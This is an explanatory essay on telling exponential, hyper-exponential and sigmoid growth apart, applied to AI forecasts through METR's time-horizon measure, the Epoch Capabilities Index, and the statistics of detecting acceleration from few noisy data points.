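# Exponential or hyper-exponential: how to tell the growth curves apart, and what evidence a claim about AI needs

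## What exponential, hyper-exponential and sigmoid growth mean

A quantity grows exponentially when it keeps doubling in the same length of time. It grows hyper-exponentially when each doubling takes less time than the one before. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, starts almost exponentially and then flattens towards a limit. The three can look much alike over a short record, but AI forecasts depend heavily on which one the forecaster assumes.

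The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach various milestones, shows how heavily a forecast can depend on the assumed shape of growth. One of its inputs is the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A single parameter sets whether time horizons grow exponentially or faster. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from the organisation that measures time horizons, that parameter could move the date at which AI fully automates coding from 2028 to 2049. The note treats this sensitivity as a fault in the model, but anyone who extrapolates a growth curve has to choose a shape for it.

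### Growth rate and doubling time

Write x for the quantity and t for time. The derivative dx/dt is the amount that x gains per unit of time, and the growth rate g is that gain divided by the current size:

g = (dx/dt) / x = d(ln x)/dt

The second equality is the chain rule of calculus. It means that the slope of a logarithmic plot at any point is the growth rate at that moment, which is why people who study growth like these plots. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 500 to 1,000.

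The doubling time follows directly. When x doubles, ln x rises by ln 2, about 0.693. If ln x climbs at a constant rate g, it needs a time of

T = ln 2 / g

to rise that far. A quantity that doubles every six months therefore has a growth rate of about 0.116 per month, or 1.39 per year. (It also quadruples in a year, which a newspaper would report as growth of 300%. The two figures agree: g is the rate at an instant, and compounding over the year does the rest.) When g is changing, ln 2 / g is the doubling time that would hold if the rate froze at its present value. With a rising rate the actual doubling comes a little sooner.

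### Curves whose growth rate stays constant or falls

For exponential growth the rate is a constant r:

dx/dt = r·x, with the solution x(t) = x₀·e^(rt)

where x₀ is the starting value. Taking logarithms gives ln x = ln x₀ + rt, a straight line with slope r. Money at a fixed rate of interest grows this way. The sum added each year keeps rising, because the same percentage applies to a larger balance, but the percentage itself stays put.

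Growth is piecewise exponential when the constant changes from r₁ to r₂ at some date b. The quantity follows x₀·e^(r₁t) until b and x₀·e^(r₁b)·e^(r₂(t − b)) afterwards. Its logarithmic plot is two straight lines that meet at a corner, called the breakpoint. A longer history may have several breakpoints.

A limit enters the equation as a brake. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on the mathematics of AI systems that help to build better AI systems, obtains the logistic curve by subtracting from the exponential equation a term that starts out tiny and grows with the square of x:

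dx/dt = r·x − r·x²/K, with the solution x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1)·e^(−rt))

In logistic growth, a quantity x has a proportional growth rate of r(1 − x/K), where K is its limit. At 1% of the limit, the rate is still 99% of r, and the curve is practically indistinguishable from an exponential. At half the limit, the rate has fallen to half of r. On an ordinary axis the curve is an S, steepest at K/2. On a logarithmic axis it starts as a nearly straight line and gradually flattens. The growth rate therefore falls from the start, even in the first half of the S, where the ordinary plot curves upwards and growth looks explosive. K is hard to estimate before the bend is plainly visible.

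### Curves whose growth rate keeps rising

Hyper-exponential growth bends upwards on a logarithmic plot. It is also called "superexponential", and *Modes of Growth in Dynamic Systems* (2012) also lists "faster than exponential" and "explosive". These terms mostly mean the same thing, but none specifies a particular curve. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal criticises forecasters for announcing a superexponential trend without writing down its equation, because infinitely many curves fit that description. Two of these curves are especially common in such forecasts and discussions.

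In double exponential growth the growth rate itself grows exponentially, from a starting value g₀:

dx/dt = g₀·e^(ct)·x, with the solution x(t) = x₀·exp[(g₀/c)·(e^(ct) − 1)]

Here c sets how quickly the growth rate rises. The logarithm of x grows exponentially, and the doubling time at the current rate, ln 2 / g, halves at regular intervals. x becomes enormous but is finite at every date. Equivalently, the growth rate rises linearly with the logarithm of x. Ord suggests this could happen if x is the number of AI researchers working on improving AI, and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their total number because they learn a little from each other. Growth would then be double exponential.

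In hyperbolic growth the growth rate rises with a power of x, which is a stronger dependence:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+k), with k > 0

To solve this, divide both sides by x^(1+k) and integrate from time zero:

(x₀^(−k) − x^(−k)) / k = a·t

x(t) = (x₀^(−k) − a·k·t)^(−1/k)

As t increases, the bracket shrinks towards zero. A number close to zero, raised to a negative power, is very large, and x becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at

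t* = 1 / (a·k·x₀^k)

Since a·x₀^k is the growth rate at the start, t* is 1 divided by k times the starting growth rate. With an initial rate of 0.1 per year, t* is ten years if k = 1 and a hundred years if k = 0.1. Johansen and Sornette (2001) stress in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any positive k, however small, is enough to make growth reach infinity in a finite time. On the logarithmic plot, the line steepens until it is vertical at t*. Mathematicians call that point a singularity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) remark in *From AGI to ASI* that writers on AI often use the word for any very rapid take-off, including exponential and double exponential growth, which have no mathematical singularity.

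Ord gives a general test for whether a growth equation has a finite end date. If dx/dt = f(x), growing by a small step dx takes time dx/f(x), so growing from x₀ to infinity takes the integral of 1/f(x) over that range. If the integral is finite, as it is for f(x) = x^1.001, so is the end date. For f(x) = x·ln x, which gives double exponential growth, the integral is ln(ln x), which grows extremely slowly but without limit, so there is no end date. Rising growth rates alone therefore don't show that a singularity is approaching. Ord's example is a quantity whose monthly growth goes from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on. It grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which eventually exceeds every exponential but is finite at every date.

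World population is the best-known case of near-hyperbolic growth, and also a warning about extrapolating it. In the figures that Johansen and Sornette use, the population of two thousand years ago, about 300 million, took more than 1,600 years to double. Growing from one billion to two billion took 123 years, from 1804 to 1927, and growing from two billion to four took only 47. On a logarithmic axis, the record up to 1970 curves clearly upwards. Johansen and Sornette put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, and an analysis forty years earlier had put it at 2026. But the growth rate had already peaked in 1970, at 2.1% a year. Johansen and Sornette interpret a singularity in the fitted formula as an idealisation that signals a coming change of regime, not as a prediction that the population will become infinite.

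### When each doubling takes ten per cent less time

Many people find a shrinking doubling time easier to picture than a differential equation. Suppose that the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less than the one before: 6 months, then 5.4, then 4.86, and so on. The total for n doublings is a geometric series:

6·(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 60·(1 − 0.9^n) months

If the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 39 months, compared with 60 months at a constant doubling time. Twenty take about 53 months, compared with 120. The total for n doublings is 60 × (1 − 0.9^n) months. As n increases, 0.9^n approaches zero and the total approaches 60 months without passing it, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. Each doubling takes a tenth of the time that remains: 6 months out of 60,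 then 5.4 out of 54.

This is also hyperbolic growth. Every time x doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 1/0.9. Since 2^0.152 is about 1/0.9, the growth rate is proportional to x^0.152, which is the hyperbolic equation with k = 0.152. A more extreme version, which Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, has k = 1. In it, computing speed first doubles in two years. AI researchers running on the faster machines then achieve the next doubling in one year and the one after that in half a year, so the doubling times, 2 + 1 + ½ + …, add up to 4 years.

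If the first doubling takes time T and each later doubling is shorter than the last by a share α, the curve reaches infinity after T/α. titotal derived this formula from the verbal description in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). *Timelines Forecast* gives its superexponential case a first doubling of 4.5 months and a reduction of 10%, so the curve reaches infinity after 45 months. That date doesn't depend on the starting value of x. As titotal observes, growth from a time horizon of a nanosecond to one of a trillion years would still finish before it. This is a reason to be wary of using the curve close to that date.

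Close to its end is also where the formula must fail. In the six-month example the fiftieth doubling lasts about a day and the hundredth about eight minutes, by which time x is some 10^30 times its starting value. No stock of chips, money or people can do that. There is an obstacle in the process as well as in the quantity: infinite growth by month 60 would take infinitely many rounds of improvement before month 60, and Ord argues that each round, whether it consists of training a model or making a new kind of chip, needs some minimum time. Beyond the end date the formula has no sensible value at all. When titotal entered the year 2030 into Lifland and Jurkovic's version, the answer was a complex number with a negative real part. (A few measures can reach infinity harmlessly. The average time between failures is infinite for a machine that never fails.)

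The curve can still be useful before then. Nobody expects exponential growth to last forever either, and people still use exponentials with good results. Ord's view, which seems right, is that a hyperbola can be a good model over a limited stretch if it predicts that stretch better than equally simple rivals do. After that, the growth rate may stop rising and settle at a high constant value, which leaves ordinary exponential growth, or it may fall and turn the whole history into a sigmoid, which Genewein and colleagues regard as the typical outcome in finite natural systems. So the formula in the example must break down by month 60, but we can't use it to predict what will happen that month.

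The table compares the hyperbolic example with three other curves by counting the doublings each has completed. The exponential doubles every 6 months throughout. The piecewise curve does the same until month 24, then doubles every 3 months. The double exponential starts with the same growth rate as the hyperbolic curve, and its rate at first rises equally fast.

| Month | Exponential | Piecewise exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
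|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 24 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 36 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| 48 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 11.6 | 15.3 |
| 60 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 16.3 | infinite |

For the first two years, the double exponential and the hyperbola are less than a fifth of a doubling apart. But the hyperbola reaches a milestone thirty doublings away in about 57 months, the double exponential in about 86, the piecewise curve in 102, and the plain exponential in 180.

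### Fast growth, a single speed-up and continuing acceleration

Growth is exponential when the proportional growth rate is constant, whether that rate is high or low. A deposit at 1% interest, which takes about 70 years to double, grows exponentially, and so does something that doubles every week. The everyday use of "exponential" to mean "fast" is therefore misleading here. Growth also isn't necessarily exponential just because the yearly gains get bigger. If x grows as t², each year adds more than the last, but the growth rate is 2/t, which keeps falling, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.

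So the claim that AI is improving very quickly is about the size of g. It may be true and important, but it is compatible with every curve described above, including the logistic.

A different claim is that growth has sped up, meaning that g has risen from one value to a higher one. In an extreme case Ord gives, AI assistance makes research ten times faster, so progress that would have followed A(t) follows A(10t) instead. Each year would bring a decade's worth of advances, which Ord thinks could be dangerous enough, but the basic shape of the curve would not change. If A(t) is exponential, A(10t) is also exponential, with a tenth of the doubling time.

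Growth is hyper-exponential only if the growth rate keeps rising, so a single speed-up is not enough. This distinction mattered in the dispute over Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast. They took a superexponential trend seriously partly because METR had found that time horizons doubled every 3.5 months in 2024–2025, compared with every 7 months over 2019–2025, though they noted that the faster figure rested on few data points. titotal replied that such a speed-up is weak evidence for their curve, because it might equally be a move to a faster exponential, or a blip. Both curves fit the same past, but after a single move the doubling time stays near 3.5 months, while on the shrinking-doublings curve each later doubling is shorter than the last. In the table, the piecewise curve and the double exponential are almost level at month 60, with 16.0 and 16.3 doublings. By month 120, the piecewise curve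 would have completed 36 and the double exponential about 61.

Ord's formal definition requires a superexponential curve to eventually overtake every exponential, which means that its growth rate must eventually pass every fixed level. A quantity whose annual growth went from 10% to 15% to 17.5%, always halving the distance to 20%, would fail that test, since a quantity growing at a steady 25% would stay ahead of it. Yet the first quantity's growth rate would rise every year, and its doublings would keep getting shorter. Ord also uses the term more loosely, counting as superexponential in shape a period in which AI takes over research and progress climbs from a human-speed exponential to a faster machine-speed one, although the climb ends. The looser sense is the workable one for actual records, because no finite set of measurements can settle whether a curve will eventually overtake every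 exponential. In this sense, growth is hyper-exponential over a period if its rate keeps rising throughout that period.

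## How the choice of measure shapes the curve

Unlike money, AI capability has no ready-made measure. Researchers have to construct one, and how they do so partly determines the shape of the growth curve. Two measures dominate the discussion. METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, and when its trend is steady, the curve is exponential. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a score that combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. When its trend is steady, the curve is a straight line. The two measures largely cover the same AI models over the same years.

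### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, and METR still follows its method with a larger set of tasks, now 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest tasks, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster is much harder and takes about eight hours.

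METR first times paid, skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, as they attempt the tasks. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four hours, the task's length is two hours. For some tasks, METR has no usable human time and relies on an estimate.

Next, an AI model attempts every task several times (six, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*), and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes:

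p = σ(β·(ln h − ln t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, and the function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each AI model has its own h and β, fitted to make its observed successes and failures as likely as possible. Large families of similar tasks get less weight per task. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. With β = 1 and a horizon of two hours, the AI model should succeed on two-thirds of one-hour attempts, a third of four-hour attempts and a fifth of eight-hour attempts.

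METR plots the horizons against the AI models' release dates only after completing these steps. It doesn't use the dates to estimate h, so nothing in the procedure forces the horizons to grow exponentially.

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that the time horizon measures how much serial human labour an AI can replace, not how long the AI can work on its own, as people often assume. AI models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of roughly that length the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

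### How the ECI puts benchmarks on one scale

The ECI uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing. If one pupil gets 70% on an easy exam and another gets 50% on a hard one, the raw marks don't settle who is better. Item response theory estimates the ability of every pupil and the difficulty of every question together, from the whole table of results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to AI models and benchmarks:

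score = σ(α·(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. No AI model needs a score on every benchmark, as long as the benchmarks have enough models in common to link them.

The equation has the same form as METR's. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, whereas Ho and colleagues infer it from how AI models perform. The ECI can therefore include benchmarks that nobody has timed, but its numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every C and every D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch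 publishes the index on a rescaled version of this scale.

On the original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, an increase of 66%. If the zero were one unit higher, the scores would be 0.60 and 1.65, an increase of 175%. The percentage is meaningless because it depends on where the zero is set, but the difference of 1.05 units can be compared with other differences on the same scale.

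Ho and colleagues also fitted a conversion between the two measures, which in minutes is

time horizon = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

Each unit of C therefore multiplies the time horizon by about 40. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, C rises by 1.05 units and the time horizon grows by a factor of 48. The fit is good (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). To the extent that it holds, a straight line on the ECI and exponential growth in time horizons are the same trend.

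### What relabelling the axis does to the verdict

If y grows exponentially, log y grows linearly and e^y grows double exponentially. The same happens with base 2, which makes the arithmetic easier to see:

| Step | log₂ y | y | 2^y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |

The values in the first column increase by 1 at each step, those in the second double, and those in the third are squared. All three columns put the steps in the same order, and anyone who knows one column can work out the others. If we know only that each step is better than the last, we have no reason to prefer one column over the others.

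Going from hours to minutes multiplies every value by 60 and leaves the growth rate unchanged. Raising y to a power changes the growth rate, but an exponential stays exponential and a hyperbola keeps the same end date. Moving the zero point of the scale can give an exponential a rising growth rate. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 grows by 100% at each step. Adding 9 to each number gives 10, 11, 13, 17, 25, 41, which grows by 10%, 18%, 31%, 47% and 64%.

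"Exponential" has a clear meaning for dollars and for operations per second because both have a real zero and their units add up. Two identical computers perform twice as many operations per second as one, and a company whose revenue doubles can pay twice as many salaries. So a claim that the doubling time of either quantity is shrinking is a claim about the world and doesn't depend on the choice of axis.

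Test scores are a much weaker guide to the shape of growth. Suppose that an AI model's capability rises by one unit a year, and that a benchmark has a slope of 1. Under the ECI's equation, its yearly scores could be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. At first the score more than doubles each year, which looks exponential or faster. It then flattens out, so the full curve is a sigmoid even though capability rose at a constant rate.

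The spacing of the capability scale also depends on an assumption about how scores relate to capability. Under the logistic function σ, going from 50% to 73% is as big a gain in capability as going from 88% to 95%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which makes the first gain more than three times the second. The two versions fitted data held back from the fitting about equally well. Pooling many benchmarks makes this choice matter less, because an AI model near the ceiling of one test is in the middle of another, but we can't determine from the scores alone which spacing is right.

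Time horizons have the advantage of being measured in minutes, which have a real zero. However, *How to game the METR plot* suggests that they may add little information to plain accuracy on METR's tasks, and the arithmetic gives this some support. There are nearly 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours. If the tasks were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the horizon would add about 6 percentage points to the share of tasks solved. The same results would then show a steady rise in the share solved and an exponential rise in the horizon.

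Hyper-exponential growth in time horizons means that the logarithm of the horizon rises at an increasing rate. If that logarithm is a linear function of ECI scores, the ECI must also rise at an increasing rate, and moving its zero or changing its unit can't create or remove that acceleration. Under the same assumption, exponential time horizons correspond to a straight ECI line, so they are no evidence that the ECI is accelerating, and a straight line is no evidence against them.

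### Human time as a unit

How long a task takes depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the whole measure depends on a very small and biased sample of people. A uniform error has little effect on the shape of the curve, though. If every task really takes a fifth of the recorded time, every horizon is five times too long, but the doubling time is unchanged.

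Errors that vary with task length are more serious. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes for which annotators estimated how long each fix would take. The estimates for the shortest group averaged about 4 minutes, but contractors who tried four of those fixes took about 33 minutes. For fixes of one to four hours, the estimates roughly matched the measured times. The estimates therefore made the short tasks look far too short, which also made the horizons of weak AI models look too short. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, both from 2024, the horizon grew about sixfold on METR's tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. The two sets of tasks also differ in content, but Kwa and colleagues think the time estimates account for part of the faster growth on SWE-bench Verified.

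An AI that succeeded at least half the time on every task that human experts can do would have an infinite 50% time horizon, because no task would be long enough to bring its success rate below half. As Kwa and colleagues point out, the time-horizon curve would have to rise faster than exponentially to get there, with a vertical asymptote at the end. The same AI could have an ordinary, finite score on the ECI. So time horizons could grow hyperbolically even if AI research never sped up.

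### Fifty or eighty per cent reliability

METR also reports the task length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time. Solving the logistic equation for p = 0.8 gives

h₈₀ = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was 4 to 6 times shorter and that the two horizons had nearly the same doubling time. On a logarithmic plot the two curves are (ln 4)/β apart, so they run parallel if β stays the same from one AI model to the next. If β rises, meaning that newer models fail less often on tasks well within their range, the 80% horizon grows faster than the 50% horizon until β stops rising.

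β is hard to estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Like other AI models, it sometimes failed on very short tasks. METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's results, its estimated 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, because without the failures on easy tasks the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% earlier. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Across the reasonable alternatives METR tried for recent AI models, the 50% horizon fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizon rose by up to 100%.

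The version that best predicted results on unseen families of tasks used a single β for all AI models. This fixes the ratio between the two horizons, so both curves have the same shape. A claim that only one curve is accelerating would therefore depend on differences in β between models, which METR found too noisy to be worth estimating for each model.

People also disagree about what an 80% horizon should mean when tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) averages over that variation, so its 80% horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task. A statistician who works with METR agreed with this approach. A 99% horizon would be more interesting for many practical purposes, but METR doesn't report one because estimating it would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

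Noise in the human times can also bend the curve. By METR's estimate, 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. The longest measured times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest AI models in particular. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. A 30% reduction is only about half a doubling, but it affects the most recent part of the record, where people look for signs of acceleration.

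### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR assumes in its regression that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They fitted the spline's shape to the data, requiring only that it never fall as human time rose and that it be the same for all 26 AI models.

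Their fuller version gives every task its own hidden difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂ human time) + family effect + the task's own deviation

The chance of success depends on the AI model's ability minus this difficulty. The version also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to end alike. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

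The function f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found it close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI models than two-minute tasks. They conclude that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

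To check this, they repeatedly fitted the curves to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the remaining fifth. Both of their versions beat the ordinary straight-line fit on all 12 scoring measures. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For some of these, the new estimate lies outside METR's original margin of error. For most individual AI models, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for their versions rests on the pooled result.

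Nguyen and Fithian don't work out what the flat stretch would do to a growth curve, but it follows from their equations. At the 50% horizon h, ability equals difficulty, up to a constant factor. If ability rises at a steady pace, then

doublings of h per year = (rise in ability per year) / (slope of f)

with ability in the same units as difficulty. Where f is nearly flat, the slope is small and the horizon races ahead. Suppose that the horizon doubles every 6 months elsewhere, and that the slope between 2 and 30 minutes is a quarter of its usual value. (The quarter is an invented figure.) Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes 3.9 doublings, which would normally take 23 months. Here they take 6. The doubling time drops from 6 months to 6 weeks and then returns to 6 months, all while ability grows at a constant rate. Anyone who fitted a curve just before the horizon reached 30 minutes would probably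 have called it hyper-exponential.

The leading AI models crossed most of the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, going from a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 39 minutes for o1 (December 2024). This doesn't explain the apparent speed-up of 2024 in METR's own graph, because METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, suitably rescaled, almost coincide with METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's graph is therefore in effect a graph of ability on an exponential axis, where steady growth in ability would appear as an ordinary exponential. The crossing would show up as a steep stretch in Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons instead. They don't claim that it explains away a bend in METR's graph, and they explicitly leave the observed exponential unchallenged.

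The result matters more for the future, because nobody knows whether f stays straight beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. If f flattens again, horizons could rise sharply without any unusual progress, and if it steepens, they could stall while AI models keep improving.

### Does AI capability have a good y-axis at all?

Some critics go further and argue that no vertical axis can show how fast AI capability itself is growing. They say a test result has to match what the test measures, such as the ability to answer maths questions, and that ability has to match what we care about, such as being good at maths. Rough matches are enough to show who is better. For example, a pianist who has passed Grade 8 is almost certainly better than one who has passed Grade 4. But both matches have to be nearly exact to show how much better, or whether the gap is widening, and the critics argue that neither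 is in AI.

On this view, the ECI's intervals come from the assumed shape of σ and the assumption that every benchmark follows that shape. The time horizon has a different weakness, because human working time may grow exponentially with difficulty. Steady gains in ability would then appear as exponential gains in minutes. Treating minutes as units of capability also leads to strange conclusions. o1's horizon was 39 minutes and o3's, a few months later, was 110, so measured in minutes, AI progressed more in those few months than in its entire previous history. The same is true of any quantity that more than doubles, but few people would describe the step from o1 to o3 that way.

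I think the argument succeeds against the bare statement that "AI capability is growing exponentially", but it is weaker against claims that name their unit, such as human time. Human time is external to both the AI models and the benchmark writers, and it means something to an employer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls it a common currency for very different tasks, and takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. Human time predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite other work that found only a weak link for video understanding and for a broad range of office-type work.

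Some changes of pace appear on several scales at once. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, and noted that growth in METR's time horizons had sped up by a similar factor that year. Distortion could explain both changes only if each scale had been separately distorted at about the same time.

The critics answer that the two distortions may have a common cause. Many of the benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, the same skills that year's new "reasoning" models were good at. METR's suite also has a gap, with few tasks between those that take a few seconds and those that take several minutes. The agreement between the two scales is therefore some evidence of a speed-up, but weaker evidence than two independent measurements would provide. A speed-up that also appeared in quantities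 with natural units, such as money earned or computing operations saved, would be much harder to attribute to the choice of scale.

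## Why a few data points cannot fix the curve

Suppose everyone accepts time horizons as the vertical axis. Telling an exponential curve from a hyper-exponential one then means estimating whether the growth rate is rising, which takes far more data than estimating the average rate. Two years of AI models are enough for a fairly good estimate of the average rate, but they give very little information about whether it is rising.

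### The standard error of a bend

Over a short stretch, almost any smooth growth curve looks like a parabola on a logarithmic axis:

log₂ x = a + bt + ct²

The growth rate, in doublings per year, is the slope b + 2ct, so over a span of T years it changes by 2cT. Growth is hyper-exponential if c is positive, exponential if c is zero, and slowing if c is negative, as on a sigmoid.

Now take n AI models with evenly spaced release dates. Each lies off the true curve by an independent random error with standard deviation σ, measured in doublings. Fitting the parabola by least squares gives these standard errors, which are the typical sizes of the errors in the estimates:

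average slope: 3.5σ / (√n·T)

c: 13.4σ / (√n·T²)

In both formulas, a coefficient's standard error is σ/√n divided by the typical (root-mean-square) size of the part of its term that the other terms can't reproduce. For the slope, that part is time measured from the middle of the record, and its typical size is T/√12. For c, it is what remains of t² after subtracting the best-fitting straight line. A straight line fits a shallow parabola well, so its typical size is only T²/√180, or about T²/13.4.

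Halving the noise σ or quadrupling the number of models halves the error in c. The time span matters more because the gap between a parabola and a straight line grows with the square of the span. Over half the time, the same curvature produces a quarter of the gap, while the noise stays the same.

For example, take 14 models over two years with σ = 0.5, so that a typical point is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.4. The standard error of c is 13.4 × 0.5 / (3.74 × 4), or about 0.45. (The constant 13.4 is exact only for many points. With 14 models in the middle of 14 equal periods the answer is still 0.45, and with the first and last at the very ends of the span it is 0.39.)

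An average growth rate of 3 doublings a year would have a standard error of only 0.23. The standard error of c is 0.45, and a c that large means that growth rises from 2.1 to 3.9 doublings a year over the two years, cutting the doubling time from 5.7 months to 3.1. Yet that curve stays within 0.3 doublings of its best-fitting straight line, well inside the noise. If the true trend were exactly exponential, chance would produce an apparent speed-up at least this large about one time in six, and an equally large slowdown just as often. To reach two standard errors, a common minimum for taking an effect seriously, the growth rate would have to quadruple within the two years, from 1.2 to 4.8 doublings a year.

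Extending the record improves the estimate of c much more than adding models within the same period. At seven models a year, four years of data would cut the standard error of c to 0.08. Getting that precision in two years would take 448 models. If growth rose from 2.1 to 3.9 doublings a year over the four years, c would be 2.8 standard errors above zero.

Telling a hyperbola from a double exponential is even harder than telling whether the curve bends, because the two functions can nearly coincide for years.

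### How noisy the real measurements are

A σ of 0.5 is about right for an AI model in the middle of METR's range. METR calculates a 95% confidence interval for each horizon by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts and recalculating the horizon. If errors in the horizon's logarithm are normally distributed, the interval is about 3.9σ wide on the log scale.

METR (2026) published figures for o3 and GPT-5 with Time Horizon 1.1, its enlarged set of tasks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the interval for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

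| AI model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, enlarged set | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h | 3.7 | 0.9 |
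| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 2.7 | 0.7 |

The upper end of the Opus 4.6 interval is 13 times the lower end, or 3.7 doublings. METR's doubling time for AI models since 2023 is 131 days, so the interval covers about 16 months of progress. At the 196-day doubling time since 2019, it covers two years. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 is real or a statistical artefact.

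The slope is much less uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, or 3.4 to 2.3 doublings a year.

### When the test runs out of long tasks

To locate an AI model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. METR has few tasks that strong models usually fail. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and according to Metavert only five take 16 hours or more. METR warns on its chart page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

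Suppose the five longest tasks in a test take 20 hours each. With β = 1 in METR's equation, an AI model with a 30-hour horizon should complete three of them on average, and one with a 60-hour horizon should complete 3.75. Doubling the horizon changes the expected result by less than one task. Shorter tasks hardly help to distinguish the two models, because both would complete nearly all of them. On two-hour tasks, their success rates would be 94% and 97%. A very long horizon therefore fits the results almost as well as a moderately long one, so the interval extends further above the estimate than below it. For Opus 4.6, it extends 2.5 doublings above and 1.3 below.

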